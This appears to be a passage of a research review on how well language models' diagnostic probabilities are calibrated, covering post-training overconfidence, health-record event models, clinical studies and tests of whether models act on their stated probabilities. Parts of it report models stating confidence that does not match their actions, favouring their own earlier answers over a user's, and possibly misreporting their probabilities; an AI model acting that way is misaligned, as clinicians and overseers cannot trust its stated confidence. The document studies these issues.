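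Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty L for a wrong answer in each question. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold with a benefit of 1 and a harm of L. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they remained overconfident and still answered too many. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

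### What post-training does to calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when it improves accuracy. OpenAI described an early case of this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Newer measurements agree. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 open trivia questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did the same for six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for all six of the latter and two of the former:

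| Model | Before post-training | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 26.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.6 | 37.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
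| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |

On MMLU, the larger model in each family was better calibrated after post-training than the smaller one. All of these models are small compared with the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in those.

The most worrying errors are those a model makes with near certainty, because no confidence threshold will catch them. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. However, their confidence measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a wordier style with more predictable filler could raise it without any change in the model's uncertainty about the fact. When they removed the chat formatting from three of the post-trained models,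 these errors fell but were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so most of the increase seems to come from changes to the weights.

The headache example shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose developers give a model one point for naming the recorded diagnosis of a patient who denied a sudden onset. The model would be right 94.7% of the time if it printed "bleed" in 2.7% of runs and "migraine" in the rest, but 97.3% of the time if it always printed "migraine". The reward therefore pushes the probability of "bleed" towards zero, whereas log loss would keep it at 2.7%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes reward training's tendency to concentrate probability on a single output. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become overconfident in wrong answers after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable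 solutions.

Instruction tuning is a harder case, because it still uses log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that calibration was much worse after preference training than after instruction tuning alone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used further training with log loss to restore calibration after reinforcement learning. But *BaseCal* (2026) reviews other research that finds instruction tuning causes overconfidence too. One possible reason is that log loss calibrates a model to its tuning examples, whose answers may be more reliable than the model's own knowledge.

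The log-loss argument gives even less support to percentages that a model writes out. A model that has learned to predict text perfectly gives the token "20%" the probability that an author would write it at that point, whether or not the author would be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their models to write a percentage for each of the four options separately. The ECE was 17 to 52 points for the base models and 41 to 71 points after post-training with the chat format. The post-trained models also gave higher confidence to an answer that appeared as their own earlier output than to the same answer from a user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

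Calibration has also varied greatly between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 answered medical licensing questions, the answers it gave an average probability of 96% were correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. Exam questions have one right answer and supply all the findings, so answering them is quite different from estimating a patient's risk.

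### Models that predict the next medical event

Models trained on health records instead of prose are the most direct counterexample to the critics. They use the same kind of network and loss, but each token is a coded event such as a diagnosis. Probability therefore isn't split between different wordings of the same event, and the frequencies come from patients instead of from what people choose to write about.

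Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, and has only 2.2 million parameters. It predicts both which of more than 1,000 diagnoses a person will receive next and how long that will take. Raising e to the power of a diagnosis's logit gives its daily rate, λ, and the probability of that diagnosis within a year is

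1 − e^(−365.25 × λ)

A logit thus converts directly into a probability of disease over a stated period, unlike a chatbot's logit. Shmatko and colleagues found that predicted rates closely matched observed cases in five-year age bands. Discrimination was moderate, with an average AUROC of 76% for the next diagnosis and 70% for predictions made ten years ahead. Without retraining, the model averaged 67% on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, compared with 69% in the equivalent British test. It predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores did, but a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than the model.

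Delphi-2M also learned the defects of its data. Participants had to be alive when they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. The data also lacked hospital records for some participants. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times as high for people who already had another hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some reflects which records the study collected, so a model can be well calibrated to a database and still make inaccurate predictions about the patients in it.

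Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, has built a much larger model called Comet (or CoMET). *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions with up to a billion parameters, developed on records of 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient, one event at a time, and estimates an event's probability as the share of futures that contain it. The largest version had an ECE of 0.4 to 5.1 points when predicting how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions a patient would have in the next year.

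Those figures are for visits. For diseases, Waxler and colleagues report mainly how well Comet ranks patients, and the results are mixed. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models that the researchers had trained for each task. But its AUROC for a first heart attack within two years was 80%, compared with 85% for the specialised model. The researchers also used Comet to produce differential diagnoses, which are lists of competing explanations for a patient's illness. At the start of the visit when patients were diagnosed, its AUROC was 82% for pancreatic cancer but only 59% for acute pancreatitis, which leaves few early signs in the records. The researchers left calibration within subgroups of patients to future work.

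Simulation also adds noise to small probabilities. For the first occurrence of a disease, Comet generated 60 futures per patient, so its lowest nonzero estimate was one in 60, or 1.7%. If a patient's true risk is 2.7% and the model is perfect, the disease would still appear in at most one of the 60 futures about 52% of the time, putting the estimate below a 2% threshold. More simulations would fix this but require more computation. Delphi-2M avoids the problem for the next event because it outputs the rates directly.

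### What is left of the three claims

Next-token prediction does not itself rule out calibrated probabilities. Log loss favours correct probabilities, base models are often calibrated on questions with short answers, and Delphi-2M shows that the method can work for disease. But the usual rewards in post-training push probability towards the favoured answer, so a chatbot's overconfidence comes mostly from that stage. Whether different rewards can correct this is a separate question. Log loss also has a limitation, because it gives no special weight to getting a small probability right when it lies near a decision threshold.

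The claim that a transformer's design prevents it from estimating and revising probabilities reliably now has little support. A transformer can represent a posterior in a toy problem, and a very small one can estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and revise them as diagnoses arrive. Neither result shows that a language model can do this reliably when the evidence comes from a patient's own words, and the martingale violations are a reason to doubt that it can.

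None of this evidence tests the claim about the system, so that claim still stands. Delphi-2M and Comet do not choose questions or decide when to stop, and a clinician or another program would have to apply the threshold. A standalone model could have excellent probabilities in its logits and still output "migraine" without asking about the onset of symptoms.

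## How accurate are the probabilities models give for diagnoses?

Language models can often rank patients by risk about as well as specialists or purpose-built statistical models. Their probabilities are less reliable, and in one hospital test they were about twelve times too high on average. Accuracy depends on the model, the patients, and how the researcher extracts a probability.

### Four ways to get a probability

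Token probability and verbalized confidence are the simplest methods. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* points out that a token probability can mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. It can also hide uncertainty when a model reasons before it answers. If the model first writes several paragraphs that end in favour of migraine, the token "migraine" will have a probability near 100%, even if the case was evenly balanced at the start.

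Verbalized confidence works with any chatbot, including those whose developers do not release token probabilities, but it is coarse. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found that models usually wrote multiples of ten, which are of little use when the decision threshold is 2%.

A third method is to run the same prompt several times and count the answers. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* used ten runs per question for GPT-4o because the researchers had no access to its token probabilities. Ten runs measure a small risk even less precisely than Comet's 60 simulated futures. Agreement between runs measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time appears certain.

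The fourth method is to train a classifier on the network's internal activations, using patients whose diagnoses are known. This measures how much information about the disease the activations hold, whether or not that information affects what the model writes. The probabilities come from the classifier, which learns how common the disease is from its training patients.

Studies also differ in which probability they measure. Those that use exam questions usually measure the probability that the model's answer is correct, which is of little help in estimating the probability of a dangerous disease the model did not name, such as the headache patient's bleed.

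### Why a low calibration error can mislead

Gao and colleagues compared three of these methods on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and asked two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, about three conditions. Physicians had confirmed or ruled out each condition by reviewing the charts. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was present in 43% of patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. For comparison, the researchers trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on the raw numbers. They used cross-validation to test it only on patients it had not trained on.

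The language models' token probabilities (mean AUROC 49.9%) and verbalized confidence (50.9%) both ranked patients no better than chance. The classifier trained on raw numbers did better on all three conditions, and a classifier trained on the models' activations nearly matched it for sepsis. The activations may only have preserved the laboratory values, leaving the classifier to learn the task itself, so this result does not show that the models had hidden diagnostic skill.

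The ECE gives a different impression of the same methods (in percentage points):

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on raw numbers | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Mistral, token probability | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| Llama, token probability | 7 | 21 | 25 |
| Mistral, verbalized confidence | 27 | 43 | 59 |
| Llama, verbalized confidence | 28 | 25 | 77 |
| Mistral, classifier on activations | 9 | 6 | 13 |
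| Llama, classifier on activations | 11 | 5 | 7 |

For sepsis, the token probabilities have a slightly better ECE than the classifier, although they cannot tell patients with sepsis from patients without it. The explanation is their narrow range, from 32.3% to 33.7%. Like the score that gave every headache patient 20%, they are almost constant, so their ECE is roughly the gap between 33% and the frequency of the disease. That gap is smallest for sepsis and larger for the two less common conditions, even though the models' output hardly changed. (The 7 points for sepsis is in fact slightly too low to fit the published range and frequency, which imply at least 9.)

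Verbalized confidence was unstable as well as inaccurate. Adding the patient's sex to the description reduced Llama's ECE for heart failure from 77 points to 1. A patient's sex provides far too little information to justify such a change, so the percentages must have depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their chance-level ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with ECE remains. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha et al., 2026) tested several models on predicting which hospital patients would die before discharge. Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, had an ECE of 2 points and an AUROC of 71.1%. MedJev, an open model built to output probabilities directly, had an ECE of 29 points and an AUROC of 92.6%. A hospital that chose between them by ECE would pick Qwen3.5-2B, which is much worse at identifying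 the patients who die.

Two models can also have similar Brier scores but very different ECEs. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude's ECE was 25 points and Gemini's was 8, but their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. An ECE of 25 points adds at least 0.25², or about 0.06, to a Brier score. Claude must therefore have offset its poorer calibration by answering more accurately or by separating its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

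### Confidence on exam questions

Most research on medical calibration uses licensing exam questions because they are plentiful and have agreed answers. For models from 2023 and 2024, token probability was a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US licensing exam. The median stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, including Phi-3-Mini, which got 44% of the questions wrong. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 51% to 70% for stated confidence, depending on the model, and 70% to 87% for token probability.

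GPT-4o was the best model tested, and its token probabilities were good enough to be useful. At the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 98% of the answers above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. Software could send the lower group to a clinician. However, the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it might work less well on new ones.

Gu and colleagues found the same advantage for token probability across six large open models. They used four sets of exam questions and one set of hospital notes, with two answers to choose from per question. Some models chose an answer and then stated a probability below 50% for it, which implies that the other answer was more likely. With most models, both the token probabilities and the stated probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, even for wrong answers. This also happened on the hospital notes,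 which were private, so memorised exam questions cannot fully explain it. But the questions about the notes covered facts such as marital status and smoking, not diagnoses.

Token probability may not always have an advantage over stated confidence. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better on several question-answering benchmarks. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of a set of children's wrist X-rays, but stated confidence has improved since then.

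Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured models' stated confidence on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5, 9.4 for Gemini 2.5 and 12.7 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 4.1 points for skin disease and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

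Some of this error is probably noise, because each ECE comes from only 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model that always gave 90% would still have an ECE of about 2 points by chance. The best current models are therefore close to calibrated on questions of this type.

The probabilities are less accurate when a question is designed to mislead. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions on which the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The researchers measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, which earlier medical research had found to be the best available method. OpenAI's o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were all overconfident, and smaller models were worse. An unusual presentation of a dangerous disease closely resembles these questions, so agreement between repeated answers may give false reassurance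 in the cases where a warning matters most.

### From exam questions to patients

Good calibration on exams does not carry over reliably to patients. Lee and colleagues tested MedJev on both, reading the probabilities of its answer tokens each time. The exam and case questions come from licensing exams and published cases, and the patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records:

| Task | Accuracy or AUROC | ECE (points) |
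|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam, five options | 72.5% accuracy | 3.9 |
| Licensing exam, four options | 75.4% accuracy | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic vignettes | 80.1% accuracy | 6.3 |
| Published case reports | 55.5% accuracy | 7.1 |
| Death in hospital | 92.6% AUROC | 28.6 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 67.1% AUROC | 27.2 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 68.8% AUROC | 19.1 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 74.5% AUROC | 14.7 |

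The model gave patients an average 31.2% probability of dying in hospital, but only 2.6% died. It overestimated the odds of death by a factor of about 17.

A model is calibrated on an exam if its probabilities match how often its medical knowledge leads to the right option. Estimating a patient's risk of death also requires the local death rate, which the patient's record does not contain. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the error to local outcome rates, and a two-parameter correction removed most of it without changing how patients were ranked by risk.

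Lee and colleagues adapted MedJev using clinical notes from the same hospital database, which may have somewhat inflated its ranking performance on these patients. But Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built from, reached an AUROC of 89.9% for death without that adaptation. Qwen's ECE was even worse, at 43 points.

Other models err differently. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* derived probabilities from tokens for sepsis, stomach cancer and acute leukaemia. Nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and the Brier scores before correction were very poor. A hospital therefore has to measure the error for each model and each condition, rather than assume that a model's estimates are always too high and scale them down.

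### Frontier models on real patients

The most informative recent test concerns delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that some patients develop after a brain bleed, usually three to fourteen days later. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital to GPT-5.5 Thinking and to two intensive care specialists with 14 and 16 years of experience. The model and the specialists estimated each patient's risk from the data available on day 1, then again with data from days 3 and 5. A separate panel found that 60 of 201 patients had developed the complication. It could not classify the other 15.

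GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 70.3% with data from the first day and 74.7% with data from all three days. The specialists' figures ranged from 71.2% to 76.4%. The model had an advantage because it could give any percentage, while the specialists chose from four broad ranges. When the researchers grouped its estimates into the same ranges, they could no longer rule out that it was substantially worse than the specialists on the first day. The improvement over time is also doubtful, because 16 patients had already developed the complication by day 5. Among the other 185 patients, the model's AUROC was 70.6% on day 1 and 71.0% on day 5.

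It was much better calibrated than MedJev was on hospital deaths. With the first day's data, its estimates were about right on average. With all three days' data they were somewhat high, and the fitted correction implies that a stated 40% meant a true risk of about 32%. Its Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189, compared with 0.210 for giving every patient the average risk of 30%. The small improvement reflects how hard the complication is to predict. A simple score based on the first brain scan had an AUROC of 71.6%.

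The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to rate its confidence in each estimate. About a quarter of its predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a confidence of 75% implies roughly that error rate, though Ay and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. Average confidence was almost the same for correct predictions (about 74%) as for incorrect ones (about 73%). This is a clearer problem, because a clinician could not have used the ratings to decide which estimates to check.

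Another study found good ranking with poorer calibration. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, asked GPT-5 to predict which of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital or leave dependent on help. GPT-5 used clinical data and a few images from each brain scan. Its AUROC was 85%, matching a model trained on 352 earlier patients from the same hospital, but its probabilities tended to be too low. As a result, using it was better than a blanket policy only at high decision thresholds, and the threshold for most dangerous conditions is low.

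Both studies suggest that frontier models can rank patients with brain bleeds about as well as the available alternatives. Results on other conditions are less consistent:

- *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* reports an AUROC of 84% for GPT-5 after surgery for a tear in the aorta. That was with worked examples in the prompt and several copies of the model in different specialist roles, and the confidence interval ran from 74% to 94%.
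- *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients* asked GPT-5 and four other models to sort patients with bleeding in the upper gut into high and low risk. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, was only 54% to 59%, where 50% is chance.

### Laboratory values and rare outcomes

At least some language models can now interpret laboratory data, despite what Gao and colleagues' results might suggest. MedJev and Qwen3.5-9B ranked patients' risk of death well from records that included laboratory measurements. However, a classifier trained on up to 1,000 local patients predicted admission from the emergency department better than MedJev, with an AUROC of 80.9% against 74.5%. Admission depends partly on how a particular hospital works, which a model cannot learn from general text.

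Models are also better at finding the numbers in a record than at calculating with them. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 30 invented outpatient notes and asked for each patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models had to apply SCORE2, the standard European formula, from memory. They extracted age, blood pressure, cholesterol and the other inputs almost perfectly, but their average error in the risk was between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, and ten of the eleven clearly underestimated the risk.

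When the researchers entered the values the models had extracted into a spreadsheet with the correct SCORE2 formula, nearly all the resulting risk categories were right. Agreement with a panel of cardiologists rose from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models' errors therefore came mostly from the calculation rather than from reading the notes. Few clinicians could apply SCORE2 from memory either, so the test mainly shows that developers should connect the model to a calculator.

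Rare outcomes are harder to assess. In Gao and colleagues' study, verbalized confidence had its highest ECE for heart failure, which affected 11% of patients and was the least common of the three conditions. MedJev's highest ECE was for death in hospital, which affected 2.6%. If a model overestimates every risk, the gap between predicted and true risk is naturally widest where the true risk is lowest. Even these outcomes are more common than many must-not-miss diagnoses.

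Researchers cannot check probabilities that low with small studies. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 1% probability of a bleed when their true risk is 2.7%. The model's figure implies about two bleeds, but on average there would be five or six. About a fifth of the time, though, there would be three or fewer by chance, and the researchers would see little sign of an error. The study of delayed cerebral ischaemia had 201 patients in its main analysis, spread over the whole range of risk, so it provides some evidence about whether a stated probability of 40% is accurate but almost none about a stated probability of 1%.

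### Clinicians' own estimates

Clinicians are not well calibrated either. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. They estimated the probability of disease in four common scenarios before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Their estimates were typically two to ten times as high as the published evidence supported, mostly because their pre-test probabilities were too high.

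They also struggled with pure arithmetic. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but is positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the probability of disease after a positive result was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 20:999.

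Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same questions to GPT-4, running each one 100 times. The table gives the evidence and the median estimates, in per cent, before the test / after a positive result / after a negative result:

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 / 46–65 / 10–19 | 80 / 95 / 50 | 72 / 95 / 25 |
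| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 / 3–9 / under 0.05 | 5 / 50 / 5 | 1 / 8 / 0.2 |
| Reduced blood supply to the heart | 1–4 / 2–11 / 0.4–3 | 10 / 70 / 5 | 3 / 69 / 5 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 / 0–8 / 0–0.1 | 20 / 80 / 5 | 26 / 90 / 5 |

GPT-4 got the arithmetic question right, and its average error was smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results. After positive results, its error was smaller for breast cancer and the arithmetic question, no smaller for pneumonia and the heart case, and larger for urinary infection. The patient in the urinary case had bacteria in his urine but no infection that needed treatment, which some clinicians recognized but GPT-4 failed to identify.

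GPT-4's updates were also inconsistent with Bayes' theorem. For the heart patient, going from 3% to 69% after a positive exercise test implies a likelihood ratio of about 72. The evidence supports a ratio of 2.0 to 2.7, and the clinicians' answers implied about 21. A negative test should have lowered the probability, but GPT-4's median estimate rose from 3% to 5%. These figures are medians over separate runs. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer models may update more consistently.

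Tests with invented cases may underestimate clinicians, who rarely state probabilities at work. But clinicians' judgements also varied widely in the newer studies. Eight physicians classified the notes used by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, and their individual agreement with the panel ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Their pooled agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o, the best model tested.

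The specialists and GPT-5.5 ranked risk about equally well in the patients with brain bleeds but made different errors. Ay and colleagues found that, among patients who went on to develop the complication, GPT-5.5 labeled 3% to 12% low-risk, depending on the day, and the specialists labeled 12% to 23% low-risk. But GPT-5.5 was also more cautious with the patients who stayed free of the complication, labeling only 31% of them low-risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Whether that caution is worth the extra scans and monitoring depends on the decision threshold, and the researchers had not given the model one.

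## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model can state accurate probabilities and still not use them when it chooses what to recommend. Suppose a model gives a perfectly calibrated 2.7% probability of a bleed to each of the 740 headache patients who deny a sudden onset. If it is told that the threshold for a scan is 2% and still recommends sending them all home, its calibration doesn't help any of them. Conversely, a model whose percentages are all far too high may still recommend scans for the right patients. In both cases, a clinician would be wrong to take the percentage as the reason for the advice.

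Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed tests of whether a model's actions fit its stated probabilities, which they call elicited beliefs. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four diagnostic tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in children. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real datasets, and the fever and colic cases came from Bayesian networks that a paediatric expert built.

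Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each case five times. They gave the model a short description of the patient and asked for the probability of the condition. They also gave it the same description in a fresh context, so that the number could not influence the choice, and asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, they counted that as deferring. Otherwise, they counted its decision as either diagnosing the condition or ruling it out.

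The tests check whether at least one weighting of the possible errors would lead a roughly rational decision-maker who held the stated probability to act as the model did, without assuming any particular weighting.

### What the action adds to the number

Suppose a model gives each of 100 headache patients a 20% probability of a bleed and recommends a scan for 50 of them. If its recommendations use no information about bleeds beyond that 20%, each group of 50 should include about 10 bleeds. If 15 bleeds are among the patients it would scan and 5 are among the rest, its recommendations reflect information that the stated probability doesn't include.

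All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, because the action was still statistically linked to the true outcome after accounting for the stated probability. To measure this link, Yamin and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the mean squared error. An asterisk marks a reduction whose 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero.

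| Model | Heart disease | Diabetes | Fever | Colic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9* | 0.9 | 1.9* | 6.9* |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4* | 0.0 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4* | 0.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6* | about 30* | 5.0 | 11.1* |

By this measure, only half of the 16 failures are clearly large enough to improve a prediction. Llama, the weakest model, has the highest average (15%), and GPT-5 with high reasoning averages 5%.

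The link between action and outcome remained, and usually grew, after the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. This is expected, because relabelling every 20% as 12% adds no information about which of those patients are ill. Recalibration can even lose information by merging neighbouring values.

The models may have acted on their own probabilities despite these failures. Gu and colleagues found that models usually write round numbers, so patients with somewhat different risks may all get 20%. Asking for the probability and the action in separate contexts also introduces noise. Two patients might both get 2% in the run that asks for a probability, even though over many runs the model would usually give the first 5% and the second 1%. In a fresh run, the model would recommend a scan more often for the first patient, who is also more likely to have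 a bleed. The recommendation would then help predict bleeds beyond what the stated probability does, even if the model followed its own estimate in every run.

This noise can be large. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages.

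### Whether choices follow the number

A model that stated random percentages and chose at random would pass the first test, so Yamin and colleagues also tested for monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient has the disease. Deferring complicates this because it may become more common and then rarer. They sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and checked whether any set of relative values for the three actions would make the choices move steadily in one direction.

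The models did much better here. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, and six were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations. In an earlier version of the analysis, which compared the actions two at a time, several of the other models did worst on choices that involved deferring. This may be partly because the prompt included a question about whether the model could make a decision but didn't explain the consequences of deferring. That question could reasonably be read as being about the model's competence rather than the patient's risk.

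### Changes of wording and the law of iterated expectation

A probability that guides decisions should not depend on how someone asks for it. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding to the prompt that they would score the answer by its squared error. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt, while Llama's changed much more.

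One instruction told the models to reason as Bayesians by estimating how common the condition is in the general population, then updating on the evidence. It shifted the probabilities more than any other instruction but did not make them more accurate on average. The typical gap from the true probability rose from 23 to 28 percentage points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and from 22 to 27 for DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 34 to 28 for Llama. The general population may have been the wrong starting point. The heart patients, for example, had all received an ultrasound scan of the heart at a hospital, so they were probably more likely to have heart disease than people in general.

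The last test was whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of iterated expectation, the rule behind the martingale property. Under this law, the probability before a question must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Yamin and colleagues asked models for all of these probabilities and weights, using a patient characteristic that the description had left out. The models' answers usually violated the law, by substantially more than those from a random forest trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and doing well on the tests of action did not guarantee doing well on this one, so a model can act consistently on probabilities that contradict one another.

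### What "belief" means in these tests

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes the information and monotonicity tests, its actions on the tested cases match those of some near-rational decision-maker who holds the stated probability. They compare a pass to a failure to disprove the stated belief. A pass would not show that the network contains such a belief, or rule out that the model systematically misreports its probabilities.

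A more serious limitation for patients is that the tests don't check whether a model weighs different errors appropriately. A model that treated a missed bleed as no worse than an unneeded scan could make coherent decisions and pass both tests, but it would be dangerous because it would send home nearly everyone with a low probability of a bleed. The tests also provide little evidence about low probabilities, where many clinical thresholds lie. The researchers spread the 200 heart cases evenly over the whole probability range, so only about ten had a true probability below 5%.

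### Following a threshold

Smolin and Wilder tested newer models and did specify how to weigh missed cases against unneeded screenings. They described 500 people from a US health survey and asked the models whether to screen each one for chronic kidney disease. Some prompts gave a probability threshold for screening, such as 10%. Others said that missing a case was nine times as bad as an unneeded screening, or offered a bet that won nine points if the person had the disease and lost one if not. All three imply the same 10% threshold under Pauker and Kassirer's formula. Each case had 16 prompts, including other decision prompts and three ways of asking for the probability. The researchers ran similar experiments on a party game and on forecasts of social science results.

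For the most capable models, one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well. It ranked them correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability kept more than 90% of that predictive power. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information beyond that number about who had the disease. This suggests that noise in single answers explains some of the failures Yamin and colleagues found, although the models and the measure were different.

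GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds were plotted, came closest to acting at the thresholds it was given. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B often missed them and responded differently to equivalent prompts. For instance, models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend screening. The lowest threshold tested was 5%, so the experiment does not show whether even Terra would follow the 2% threshold for the headache patients.

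Models seem to adjust less well to the penalty for a wrong answer when the uncertainty is about their own answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that raising this penalty barely changed how often models declined to answer, even though their stated confidence was informative. Kalai and colleagues found that newer models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With high penalties, a simple rule of declining whenever stated confidence fell below a threshold would have avoided large losses. This is a reason to have software, rather than the model, apply the threshold.

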